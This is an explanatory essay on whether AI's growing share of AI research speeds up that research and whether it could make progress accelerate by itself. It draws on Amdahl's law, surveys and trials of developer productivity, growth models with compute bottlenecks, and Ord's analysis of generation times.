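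The two camps also disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If setting directions is only a single-digit percentage of the work, people could concentrate on that and steer far more research, even if Claude never develops good taste. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect quick gains where success is easy to check, such as in making existing systems more efficient, but don't think those gains will lead to explosive progress. In their paper with Kirgis, they concede that nobody knows how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research and how much on improving a well-defined score.

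## Does a larger share make research faster?

If people only chose the directions and AI did everything else, research would go faster than it does without AI. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives a first estimate of how much faster.

### Amdahl's law

Take a project that people would finish in 100 days without AI. AI takes over a share s of the work, measured in hours at pre-AI speed, and does it k times as fast as people would. People still need 100 × (1 − s) days for their part, and AI needs 100 × s/k days for its part. Dividing the old time by the new time gives

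speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

Suppose a project would take people 100 days. If AI does 80% of the work (s = 80%) and does it 10 times as fast as people would (k = 10), people need 20 days for their part and AI needs 8 for the rest. The project takes 28 days instead of 100, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast.

| AI's share of the work | AI twice as fast as people | AI 10 times as fast | AI takes no time |
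|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 26% | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 100 |

When AI does a small share of the work, its speed hardly matters, because people's part takes up nearly all the time. Even if Anthropic's index measured hours, its rise from about 1% to about 26% between February and August 2026 would make the work only 1.3 times as fast.

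The formula leaves out the time people spend checking AI's work. Suppose checking takes them a fifth as long as doing the work themselves. In a 100-day project, with a share of 90% and an AI that is 10 times as fast, people spend 10 days on their own part and 18 days checking, and AI takes 9 days. The project takes 37 days, so the speed-up falls from 5.3 to 2.7. Even an AI that did all the work instantly would speed up the project only fivefold. If checking took as long as doing the work, AI would make the project no faster.

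The formula also assumes that people and AI take turns. If they could work at the same time, the project would take as long as the slower of the two parts. In the 90% example, leaving checking aside, the project would take 10 days instead of 19, a speed-up of 10 over the original 100 days. Few projects allow this throughout, since nobody can interpret an experiment before it has run. But a researcher with several projects can think about one while agents work on another.

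### When people change what they work on

The formula's third assumption is that people keep doing the same tasks, but they usually don't. A researcher might spend half of a 40-hour week on coding and half on everything else. If AI makes her coding 10 times as fast, her old week's work takes 22 hours, so by Amdahl's law she is 1.8 times as fast.

She will probably fill the other 18 hours, though. If she still spends 20 hours on coding and 20 on everything else, she produces 10 times as much code and the same amount of everything else. That work would have taken her 220 hours without AI, so she is 5.5 times as fast on the tasks she now does. Both 1.8 and 5.5 correctly measure how much faster AI makes her.

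The increase in the value of her work depends on what the extra code is worth, so neither number measures it. If code is useless without a matching amount of thought, she should keep the old proportions of the two, and her work becomes worth 1.8 times as much. If extra code can partly make up for less thought, the gain is larger. Economists often model this case by multiplying the two inputs and taking the square root, which gives √10, or about 3.2 times as much. If code could replace thought entirely, she could code all week and produce 10 times as much.

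Research can speed up by more than the limit given by Amdahl's law if people shift towards the work that AI does well. For instance, a laboratory with enough chips can run many more experiments instead of choosing them carefully.

### Asking people how much AI helps

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and company founders, and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about value were between 1.4 and 2 times. One of these questions was how many months it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, and another was how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

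METR had expected the answers about speed to be higher, because AI leads people to take on tasks that have become quick but don't matter much. Its example is a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard the project doesn't need.

The median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample wasn't representative. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this is because they know how wrong such estimates have been in the past. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had published work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain.

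The 130 research staff Anthropic polled in March 2026 gave a higher figure of about 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the gap is probably real, because they had the model before its release. The wording of the question may explain some of the rest. Anthropic asked about the kinds of projects people would have worked on regardless, so the researcher above should answer 1.8. METR suspects that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, which would give 5.5. Anthropic concedes that many respondents may not have thought hard about such subtleties.

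A smaller survey, of 16 staff, mattered more to Anthropic's safety decisions. The company relied mainly on it in its February 2026 risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research. Respondents judged whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several faults. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so people who put the chance at 1% and people who put it at 49% had to give the same answer. Five people at first chose a higher answer, and Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they meant. METR thinks people may feel pressure in such a conversation to give the less alarming answer, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. METR also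 objected that Anthropic counted one of the five as a "no" even though that person never answered the question directly.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of such automation. Sixteen answers on such a coarse scale could not have shown how much the model was speeding up research.

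### Trials with and without AI

Self-reports can be wrong even about whether AI speeds work up or slows it down. In METR's randomised trial of February to June 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). They overestimated AI's benefit by an average of 40 percentage points, so they believed it had saved them time. The trial is weak evidence about current models, because the developers used the tools of early 2025.

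METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first trial, making them about 1.2 times as fast. For the 47 new developers, the cut was 4%. Both confidence intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

METR thinks both figures are probably too low because some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of their tasks that were randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to turn down the study. METR believes AI was helping developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

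### A company that set out to double its output

A study based on a company's own records doesn't have to ask anyone to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The company did not limit how much its developers could spend on AI tools.

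Output rose from 21.2 pull requests per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. Some of that rise may have had other causes, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Starting to use AI added only about 12%, and the rest came as developers used it more. Two other statistical methods gave estimates below 1.2, one of which was not statistically significant. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use, but the size of the gain remains uncertain.

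The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and He and colleagues found no sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to meet the public target. Developers worked about one extra day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. An AI that did 90% of the work 10 times as fast would have multiplied output by 5.3. We can use the actual gain to estimate how much human time an AI-authored pull request still took. If pull requests are otherwise alike and developers work the same hours, a gain of 1.46 times means that each one took about 65% of the time a person would have needed without AI, and a gain of 2.09 times means about 42%. The true figures are probably somewhat lower, because the pull requests also became larger, but AI-authored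 pull requests evidently still took considerable human time.

Review took some of that time. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones written by people. The company coped mostly by letting AI do more of the reviewing. The proportion of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%, while the proportion that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the proportion that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, but this measure would miss problems that take years to appear, such as code that nobody understands well enough to maintain.

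He and colleagues regard their result as an upper bound for the software industry, because this company had unlimited budgets and a lot of new code. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. A frontier laboratory might gain more, because it has newer models and staff who know them well. But its researchers also do much that isn't coding, and faster coding only partly speeds up the rest of their work.

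### Eight times the code, less than twice the pace

At Anthropic, the amount of code merged per engineer hardly changed from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code and not just suggest it. It rose faster in 2026, as Claude began to work alone for longer, and by the second quarter it was eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

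Speeding up one part of a project speeds up the whole project by less, which is known as Amdahl's law. If coding used to take 60% of the hours on a project and now goes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the project goes only 2.1 times as fast.

The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is in people's output, including work other than coding. Research also needs chips, so its output rises less than people's productivity, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. If labour has a weight of one third, roughly the share of salaries in the cost of training models, and everything else is held fixed, quadrupling staff output multiplies research effort by the cube root of 4, or about 1.6. Doubling research effort would take an eightfold gain in staff output. This rough calculation overstates the gain in research effort if experiments are already waiting for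 chips.

It does fit what Anthropic has said about its overall pace. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says the model does not cross its threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration" and is not close to substituting for its researchers and engineers. In August the company still did not believe AI had doubled the speed of its research. The word "attributable" matters because a laboratory could also double its pace by buying more chips or hiring more people.

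A company can therefore produce eight times the code and four times the output per person while its pace less than doubles. However, Anthropic's judgement about its own pace is not independent, and the situation may have changed since August. Some staff reported a 12-fold gain in the autumn, and the cube root of that is 2.3, which is more than a doubling of pace. If they overestimated the gain by a factor of two, the result is 1.8, slightly less than a doubling.

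### Why the share runs ahead of the speed

Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of Anthropic's research in August, but that much involvement can still leave the pace of research less than doubled. Suppose, using invented speeds, that the index measured hours and that work Claude led went 10 times as fast as before, while work on which it collaborated went 1.5 times as fast. Of every 100 days of research at the old speed, Claude would lead 26, collaborate on 66 and have little part in the remaining 8. The same research would now take about 55 days (2.6 + 44 + 8), so the overall pace would be about 1.8 times the old one.

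| Kind of work | Days without AI | Days with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads | 26 | 2.6 |
| Claude collaborates | 66 | 44 |
| Little or no part for Claude | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 100 | 54.6 |

The research would go 1.8 times as fast. If the work Claude leads took no time, that would save only another 2.6 days. If instead collaboration made work 2 times as fast rather than 1.5, that would save 11 days, and the research would go 2.3 times as fast. Although the 26% made the headlines, most of the remaining time in this example goes on work that people and Claude do together, and there is no published figure for how much faster that work has become.

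Laboratories tend to start by handing AI the tasks it does well, and these may not be the tasks that were holding up the next model. Speeding up some parts of research also creates more work for the slower parts. Anthropic says that its staff, working with highly capable models, now come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, which takes longer when there are more.

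### Large gains before full automation

By the same formula, the gains in speed are small at first and very large later. When AI's own time is negligible, halving the share of the work that people do doubles the speed of research. Raising AI's share from 90% to 95% therefore doubles the speed, just as raising it from zero to 50% does.

METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report overlooked acceleration before full automation. In METR's example, AI does all the engineering, runs the experiments and analyses the results while people still set the overall direction, which could by itself speed up progress enormously. In the invented project from earlier sections, choosing directions took 5% of the hours. If AI did everything else 10 times as fast as people, the project would go 6.9 times as fast. If AI's part took no time, it would go 20 times as fast.

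Those figures assume that the supply of chips for experiments keeps up and that nobody has to check the results. If checking the AI's work took people a fifth of the hours the research used to take, the limit on the speedup would fall from 20 times to about 4. If it took a fiftieth, the limit would be about 14. Once AI does most of the work, a laboratory may gain more from making that work easier to check than from making the AI faster.

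Laboratories are already trying to hand the checking over to AI. Anthropic now has Claude automatically review proposed changes to its code before they can be merged. The company estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Anthropic's engineers had missed all of those bugs, so the reviewer would have been a useful addition. But the test doesn't show whether Claude could replace human reviewers, because it didn't include the bugs that they catch and Claude might miss.

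Research results are harder to check than code. A faulty change to a website often causes a visible failure within days, but a wrong conclusion about which training method is better may not cause one until the laboratory has used the method in a large training run.

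## How large must the share be before progress accelerates by itself?

Amdahl's law describes a one-off gain. If AI makes research twice as fast and then stops improving, research stays at double speed. For progress to accelerate by itself, the faster research has to produce AI that is better at research, and that gain has to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next improvement. An economic growth model shows how large AI's share must be for this to happen.

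### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones proposed the model in 1995 for technological progress in general. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithmic efficiency, A:

Ȧ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Ȧ is the increase in A per unit of time, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ measures crowding among researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

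The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency:

g = Ȧ/A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If β is zero, the growth rate doesn't depend on how much researchers have already found. If β is 0.3, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 19% unless more researchers join.

Steady growth therefore requires a growing research workforce. To keep g constant, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so λ/β doublings of efficiency accompany each doubling of research labour. The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.3, r is 2, and doubling research labour eventually quadruples efficiency.

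### Adding AI to the workforce

Now let AI do a share s of the research labour:

L = H^(1−s) · (K·A)^s

H is human labour and K is the compute for running AI researchers. K is multiplied by A because better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

g = δ · H^(λ(1−s)) · K^(λs) · A^(λs−β)

Suppose the laboratory hires nobody and buys no chips, so that H and K stay fixed. The growth rate then changes only through A^(λs−β). Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λs), because there is more AI labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the next ideas are harder to find. Growth accelerates if

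λs > β, which is the same as s > 1/r.

AI's share has to exceed 50% if r is 2, and 83% if r is 1.2. If r is 0.8, the share would have to exceed 125%, so progress slows down even when AI does all the research. At a share of 100%, the condition is that r exceeds 1, which is how Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* presents it.

The next table shows how long later doublings of efficiency take, in months, when λ = 0.6, β = 0.3 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

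| AI's share | 1st doubling | 2nd | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 14.8 | 27.6 | 78.0 |
| 25% | 12 | 13.3 | 18.2 | 30.6 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 75% | 12 | 10.8 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| 100% | 12 | 9.7 | 5.2 | 1.8 |

The change at 50% is gradual. Just above the threshold, the acceleration would take years to notice. Far above it, doubling times in this model shrink so quickly that efficiency becomes infinite within a few years. That can't happen in reality, partly because of the generation time, which the model leaves out.

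Smith reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the equation, that means β is above zero. This makes an explosion less likely but doesn't rule it out, because λs could still be larger than β.

### A weight, not a count

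In this model, s is the exponent on AI labour, which is the percentage by which research labour rises when AI labour rises by 1%. It isn't a share of tasks, hours or lines of code, so the 26% from Anthropic's index isn't comparable with 1/r.

The best guide to s is AI's share of spending on research labour. In the invented project from earlier sections, AI did 63% of the work measured in hours but accounted for about 7% of the spending, far below the 50% needed if r is 2.

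Progress can also speed up for a while below the threshold if s is rising. Suppose AI labour is 100 times human labour, λ is 0.6, and s rises from 10% to 25%. The pace of research then increases by a factor of 100^(0.6 × 0.15), or about 1.5. If s then stayed at 25%, with r = 2 and no new staff or chips, growth would slow again.

CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, on METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic, reports that the models' benchmark capabilities had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. But Anthropic didn't hold its staff and chips fixed during that year. *Iron Makes Iron*, a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee, relays the objection that Anthropic's gains seem to come from capital spending on compute, which is growing even faster than the gains. METR is confident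 that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Even if METR is right, a laboratory can double its pace because AI's share has risen and still be below the threshold.

### How large is r?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, which includes compute as well as people. They assume both have tripled each year, so r equals 1. At that value, AI would have to do all the research just to keep progress from slowing.

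Other published estimates of efficiency growth range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, and research effort may have grown more slowly than threefold. In the table below, "pretraining" means the main training run.

| Growth of efficiency per year | What the estimate covers | Share needed if effort triples each year | Share needed if effort doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | Never enough | Never enough |
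| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | Never enough | 76% |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 100% | 63% |
| 3.5 times | All stages of training | 88% | 55% |
| 10 times | All stages of training | 48% | 30% |

The threshold could therefore be 30%, or it could be impossible to reach. Researchers infer efficiency from the improvement in models that growth in training compute doesn't explain, and estimates of that compute have been uncertain since 2024. The method also assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate, which is no longer true once AI starts to change the pace of research.

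Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a higher estimate of the loop's strength. Across several areas of machine learning and computer science, they found that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts r above 1. But they measured effort by the number of human researchers in the field. If those researchers also had more chips each year, some of the progress they attribute to people came from the chips.

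The estimate of r falls substantially when research effort includes compute as well as staff. *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) reports that efficiency tripled each year while staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute about 3.7-fold, according to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum. Counting only staff gives an r of about 1.3, while giving compute a two-thirds weight in research effort lowers r to about 1.

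The weight of compute also limits the share AI can take over. If chips for experiments have a weight of two thirds, labour has one third, so s can't rise above 33% even when AI has replaced every researcher. At that limit, r would have to exceed 3 for progress to accelerate by itself. This is why Ho and Whitfill conclude that compute bottlenecks cut the effective returns to research roughly threefold, to below 1.

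All these estimates are based on human researchers, and a million copies of one model may duplicate each other's work more than people do. Naam points out in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that modellers have mostly assumed large gains from extra AI researchers. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. A 2026 paper by Alan Chan and others, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast, or a λ of about 1.4.

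Naam interprets experiments with teams of agents as showing that gains on harder problems are logarithmic at best, meaning that each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount. In the growth equation, λ would then keep falling as the number of agents rose, and r would fall with it. He concedes that the experiments aren't perfect and that when agents work on separate problems, the number they solve can grow in proportion to the number of agents. Much of AI research consists of separate experiments, so crowding may be less severe in a laboratory than on a single hard problem, at least while there are enough chips.

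The meaning of r varies between papers. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for example, uses it for a different quantity, so his values can't be used in the formula 1/r.

### When tasks need each other

The model so far treats s as a constant, which assumes that AI and people can replace each other smoothly. Under this assumption, a laboratory with one researcher left could produce any amount of research by running more AI. That seems wrong if the researcher has to approve every experiment.

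Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed the alternative for the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). If research consists of many tasks that are each of little use without the others, a task that AI takes over becomes cheap and plentiful, and doing more of it adds hardly anything. The tasks that people still do then limit progress, so most of the spending goes to them. AI can therefore do a rising share of the tasks while its weight in production falls.

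How far this goes depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of labour rises by 1% relative to the price of another input, a laboratory uses σ% more of that input per person. The smooth model above has σ = 1. When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, because having more of one makes the other more valuable.

To see the effect, let AI do a fraction a of the tasks, let N be the amount of AI labour, and spread both kinds of labour evenly over their own tasks. If σ between tasks is 0.5, the model gives

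AI's weight / people's weight = (a / (1−a))² × H/N.

| Tasks that AI does | AI labour relative to human labour | AI's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 50% |
| 80% | 100 | 14% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 7% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 91% |
| 99% | 100,000 | 9% |

From the first row to the third, AI's share of tasks rises from 50% to 90%, but its weight falls from 50% to 7%. With r = 2, the laboratory would have moved away from the threshold even as every public measure of automation went up. AI's weight rises again when it takes over most of the remaining tasks, as in the fourth row. But if AI then becomes 100 times more plentiful while people keep the last 1% of tasks, its weight falls sharply again.

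So AI has to keep taking over new tasks quickly, compared with how fast it becomes cheaper at the old ones. AI could take over people's remaining work fairly soon if that work is mostly approving changes, but if it is judgement that models are slow to acquire, AI's weight may stay low for years.

### Can labour replace chips?

The same question applies to the chips used for research experiments. A laboratory with plenty of labour and few chips can design its experiments more carefully, test ideas at small scale and skip the unpromising ones, but it still needs chips to run some experiments.

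Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what would follow for a laboratory that has an AI able to replace its human researchers completely and a fixed supply of chips. In the notation used above, explosive growth has these conditions:

| Labour and research compute | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ > β, so r must exceed 1 |
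| In between (σ = 1) | λ × labour's weight > β, so labour's weight must exceed 1/r |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β < 0, so ideas must get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible. If ideas got easier to find as research advanced, human researchers could have set off an explosion without any AI.

Whitfill and Wu then estimated σ from the choices of four laboratories: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If laboratories respond to such a change by using a lot more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are substitutes.

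The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, if the price of compute halves relative to wages, a laboratory uses about six times as much compute per employee. If this estimate is right, labour and compute are good substitutes, and a limited supply of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The other version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the latest models. Chips got cheaper, but models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories still spent a growing part of their budgets on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without the experiments. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

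The two answers come from the same data, which are too weak to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the version with large experiments, because it implies that the number of such experiments a laboratory could run never changed. They also pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites, and their staff numbers don't separate researchers from sales or operations staff.

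The result could also change if AI became better than people at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones. If a laboratory could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth the size of its latest model as from a full-size one, it could run 1,000 times as many useful experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu hold this skill constant, but an AI that kept improving at it could ease the bottleneck even if labour and experiments were strict complements.

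More recently, METR found no convincing evidence at Anthropic of major bottlenecks that could slow progress over the next year, CNA reports. This gives some support to those who expect acceleration, but it is hard to assess because, as thezvi notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

### Running into a ceiling

Even if chips for experiments are plentiful, training compute may limit what better algorithms can do. Past algorithmic progress has helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version of this, in which capability C depends on training compute T as follows:

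C = min(A, T) × T

If A and T are both 10, capability is 100. Raising A to 1,000 while T stays at 10 leaves capability at 100, because the model is too small to use the better algorithms. An AI research workforce would then have to wait for more chips, no matter how many ideas it had.

Real algorithms are unlikely to depend this much on scale. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms for large models because laboratories kept building large models and had little reason to look for other kinds of algorithm. If the supply of compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers would presumably look harder for improvements that work at a fixed size.

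Progress could also stall if AI can improve only some of the algorithms. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one. Making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency by a factor of 1.8, and no further improvement to it can raise overall efficiency beyond a factor of 2. While the gains last, growth may satisfy the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call such a period a "growth spurt", because it ends unless AI also learns to improve the other process.

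A spurt could also be narrow. AI might become much better at tasks whose results can be checked automatically, including a good deal of algorithm design, while improving less at other work. Algorithmic efficiency would then improve faster, but most people outside software and mathematics might notice little.

### Loops through hardware and the economy

The models above hold chips fixed, so they may overstate how hard it is for progress to accelerate. Better AI can help design chips, and a laboratory with better AI earns more and can buy more chips.

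*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for further research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns.

In an invented example, a 1% improvement in software adds 0.8% to the yearly improvement in software and 0.4% to that in hardware. A 1% improvement in hardware adds 0.6% to the yearly improvement in hardware and 0.3% to that in software. Each sector on its own has a strength below 1 (0.8 for software and 0.6 for hardware), so its growth rate would fall. Together they have a strength of 1.06 (the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix formed by the four numbers), so growth accelerates.

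In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research, along with 5% automation in other sectors, leads to a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The simulation starts from full automation of software research, which no laboratory has reached.

These wider loops may also be slow. Chip factories take years to build, which is partly why Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their estimate. They also say the economy may not grow fast enough to keep funding AI research on this scale.

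### One more point on the capability index

None of these models includes a direct measurement of how much a better AI helps research today. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index to get at it. In their version, acceleration becomes self-sustaining if

r × (rise in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

As explained above, they take r to be 1. For the last factor they use 6.5, which they get by comparing models' ECI scores with the compute used to train them. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling training compute, so with a factor of 6.5, either doubling adds about 4.5 ECI points.

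Research effort therefore has to rise by 1/6.5, or about 15%, for each extra point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

Nobody has measured that, so the estimate uses a longer comparison. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Claude Code. At the time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. So the loop was getting a little under 60% of the boost it needed.

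A 1% rise in efficiency was raising research effort by about 0.56%, which in the simple model corresponds to an AI share of 56%. If r is 1, the threshold is 100%, but if r were above about 1.8, a share of 56% would be enough. Efficiency growth of sevenfold a year would put r at about 1.8 if research effort tripled over the same year. Published estimates of efficiency growth go up to tenfold a year, so the choice of estimate alone can change whether 56% is enough.

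Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold gain is very likely too high. It comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. More importantly, it describes how productive staff felt, and research needs chips as well as staff. With the one-third weight for labour from the previous section, a fourfold gain in staff output multiplies research effort by only 1.6, or about 3% for each of the 16 points.

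An average over 16 points could also hide a rising trend. If the first eight points had raised staff output to 1.5 times its original level and the next eight had raised it to 4 times its original level, the gain would have been 5% a point at first and 13% later. Cunningham and colleagues think that the effect of each point is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) identifies the effect of better models on the pace of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the loop.

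### Why Naam sees a much larger gap

Naam writes that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. The figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

Most of this difference can come from how each converts a better model into more research. The 9% figure comes from taking the staff's fourfold gain at face value and treating it as a gain in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use it to argue that even this generous figure falls short, so the 1.7-fold gap is closer to a minimum than to a best guess. Lowering the gain to 3% per point, to account for how much research also depends on chips, makes the gap about fivefold.

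Naam emphasises that AI activity has grown much more than results. Researchers at OpenAI used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per person, but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If the tokens alone had caused the increase, a 1% rise in AI use would have produced only about 0.1% more experiments, which would be a weight of about 10%. The figure is rough, because experiments also depend on chips and one good experiment can be worth more than ten poor ones.

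Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the loop's strength, which shows what such a weight would imply. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI by how much an extra ECI point is worth compared with running more AI. Older estimates put that second number between 0.15 and 0.3. At the higher estimate, a laboratory would have to spend at least 51% of its research budget on running AI to reach the 15% threshold, and at the lower estimate even 100% would fall slightly short. If the share were 10%, the loop would be 5 to 10 times too weak, the same range as Naam's.

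No laboratory has published that spending share. Naam calls his calibration tentative and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In both calculations, the loop is too weak to sustain itself, but a 1.7-fold gap could close within a few model releases if each point keeps adding more than the last. Closing a tenfold gap would probably require new AI abilities, such as choosing research directions well or learning much more from small experiments.

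Later reports from Anthropic's staff could support either view. In the autumn of 2026, those using the company's most capable internal model put their gain at about 12 times on average, according to The Indian Express. That is three times the figure from the Mythos Preview survey. Taken at face value, this tripling would put the loop above the threshold if it took fewer than about seven ECI points, or fewer than two and a half after allowing for the weight of chips.

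## Why does the time between systems matter?

In the previous section's growth equation, every improvement takes effect at once, but in a laboratory many improvements do not help research until someone trains a new model that uses them.

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calls growth "singular" if it passes every finite level before a fixed date. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from August 2026, he argues that singular growth is much harder than the usual equations suggest, because AI improves in steps and each step takes time. He isn't sure anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. But a model with a singularity could still fit a long stretch of real growth, as an exponential curve fits a population's growth before the population runs out of room.

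### Ord's theorem

Ord numbers the rounds of the loop. Capability after n rounds is A_n, and the nth round takes a time T_n, which is its generation time. Round n therefore ends at T_1 + T_2 + … + T_n, and capability stays at A_n until the next round ends. His theorem is that growth is singular if, and only if, two conditions both hold:

1. The durations of all the rounds add up to a finite time.
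2. The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

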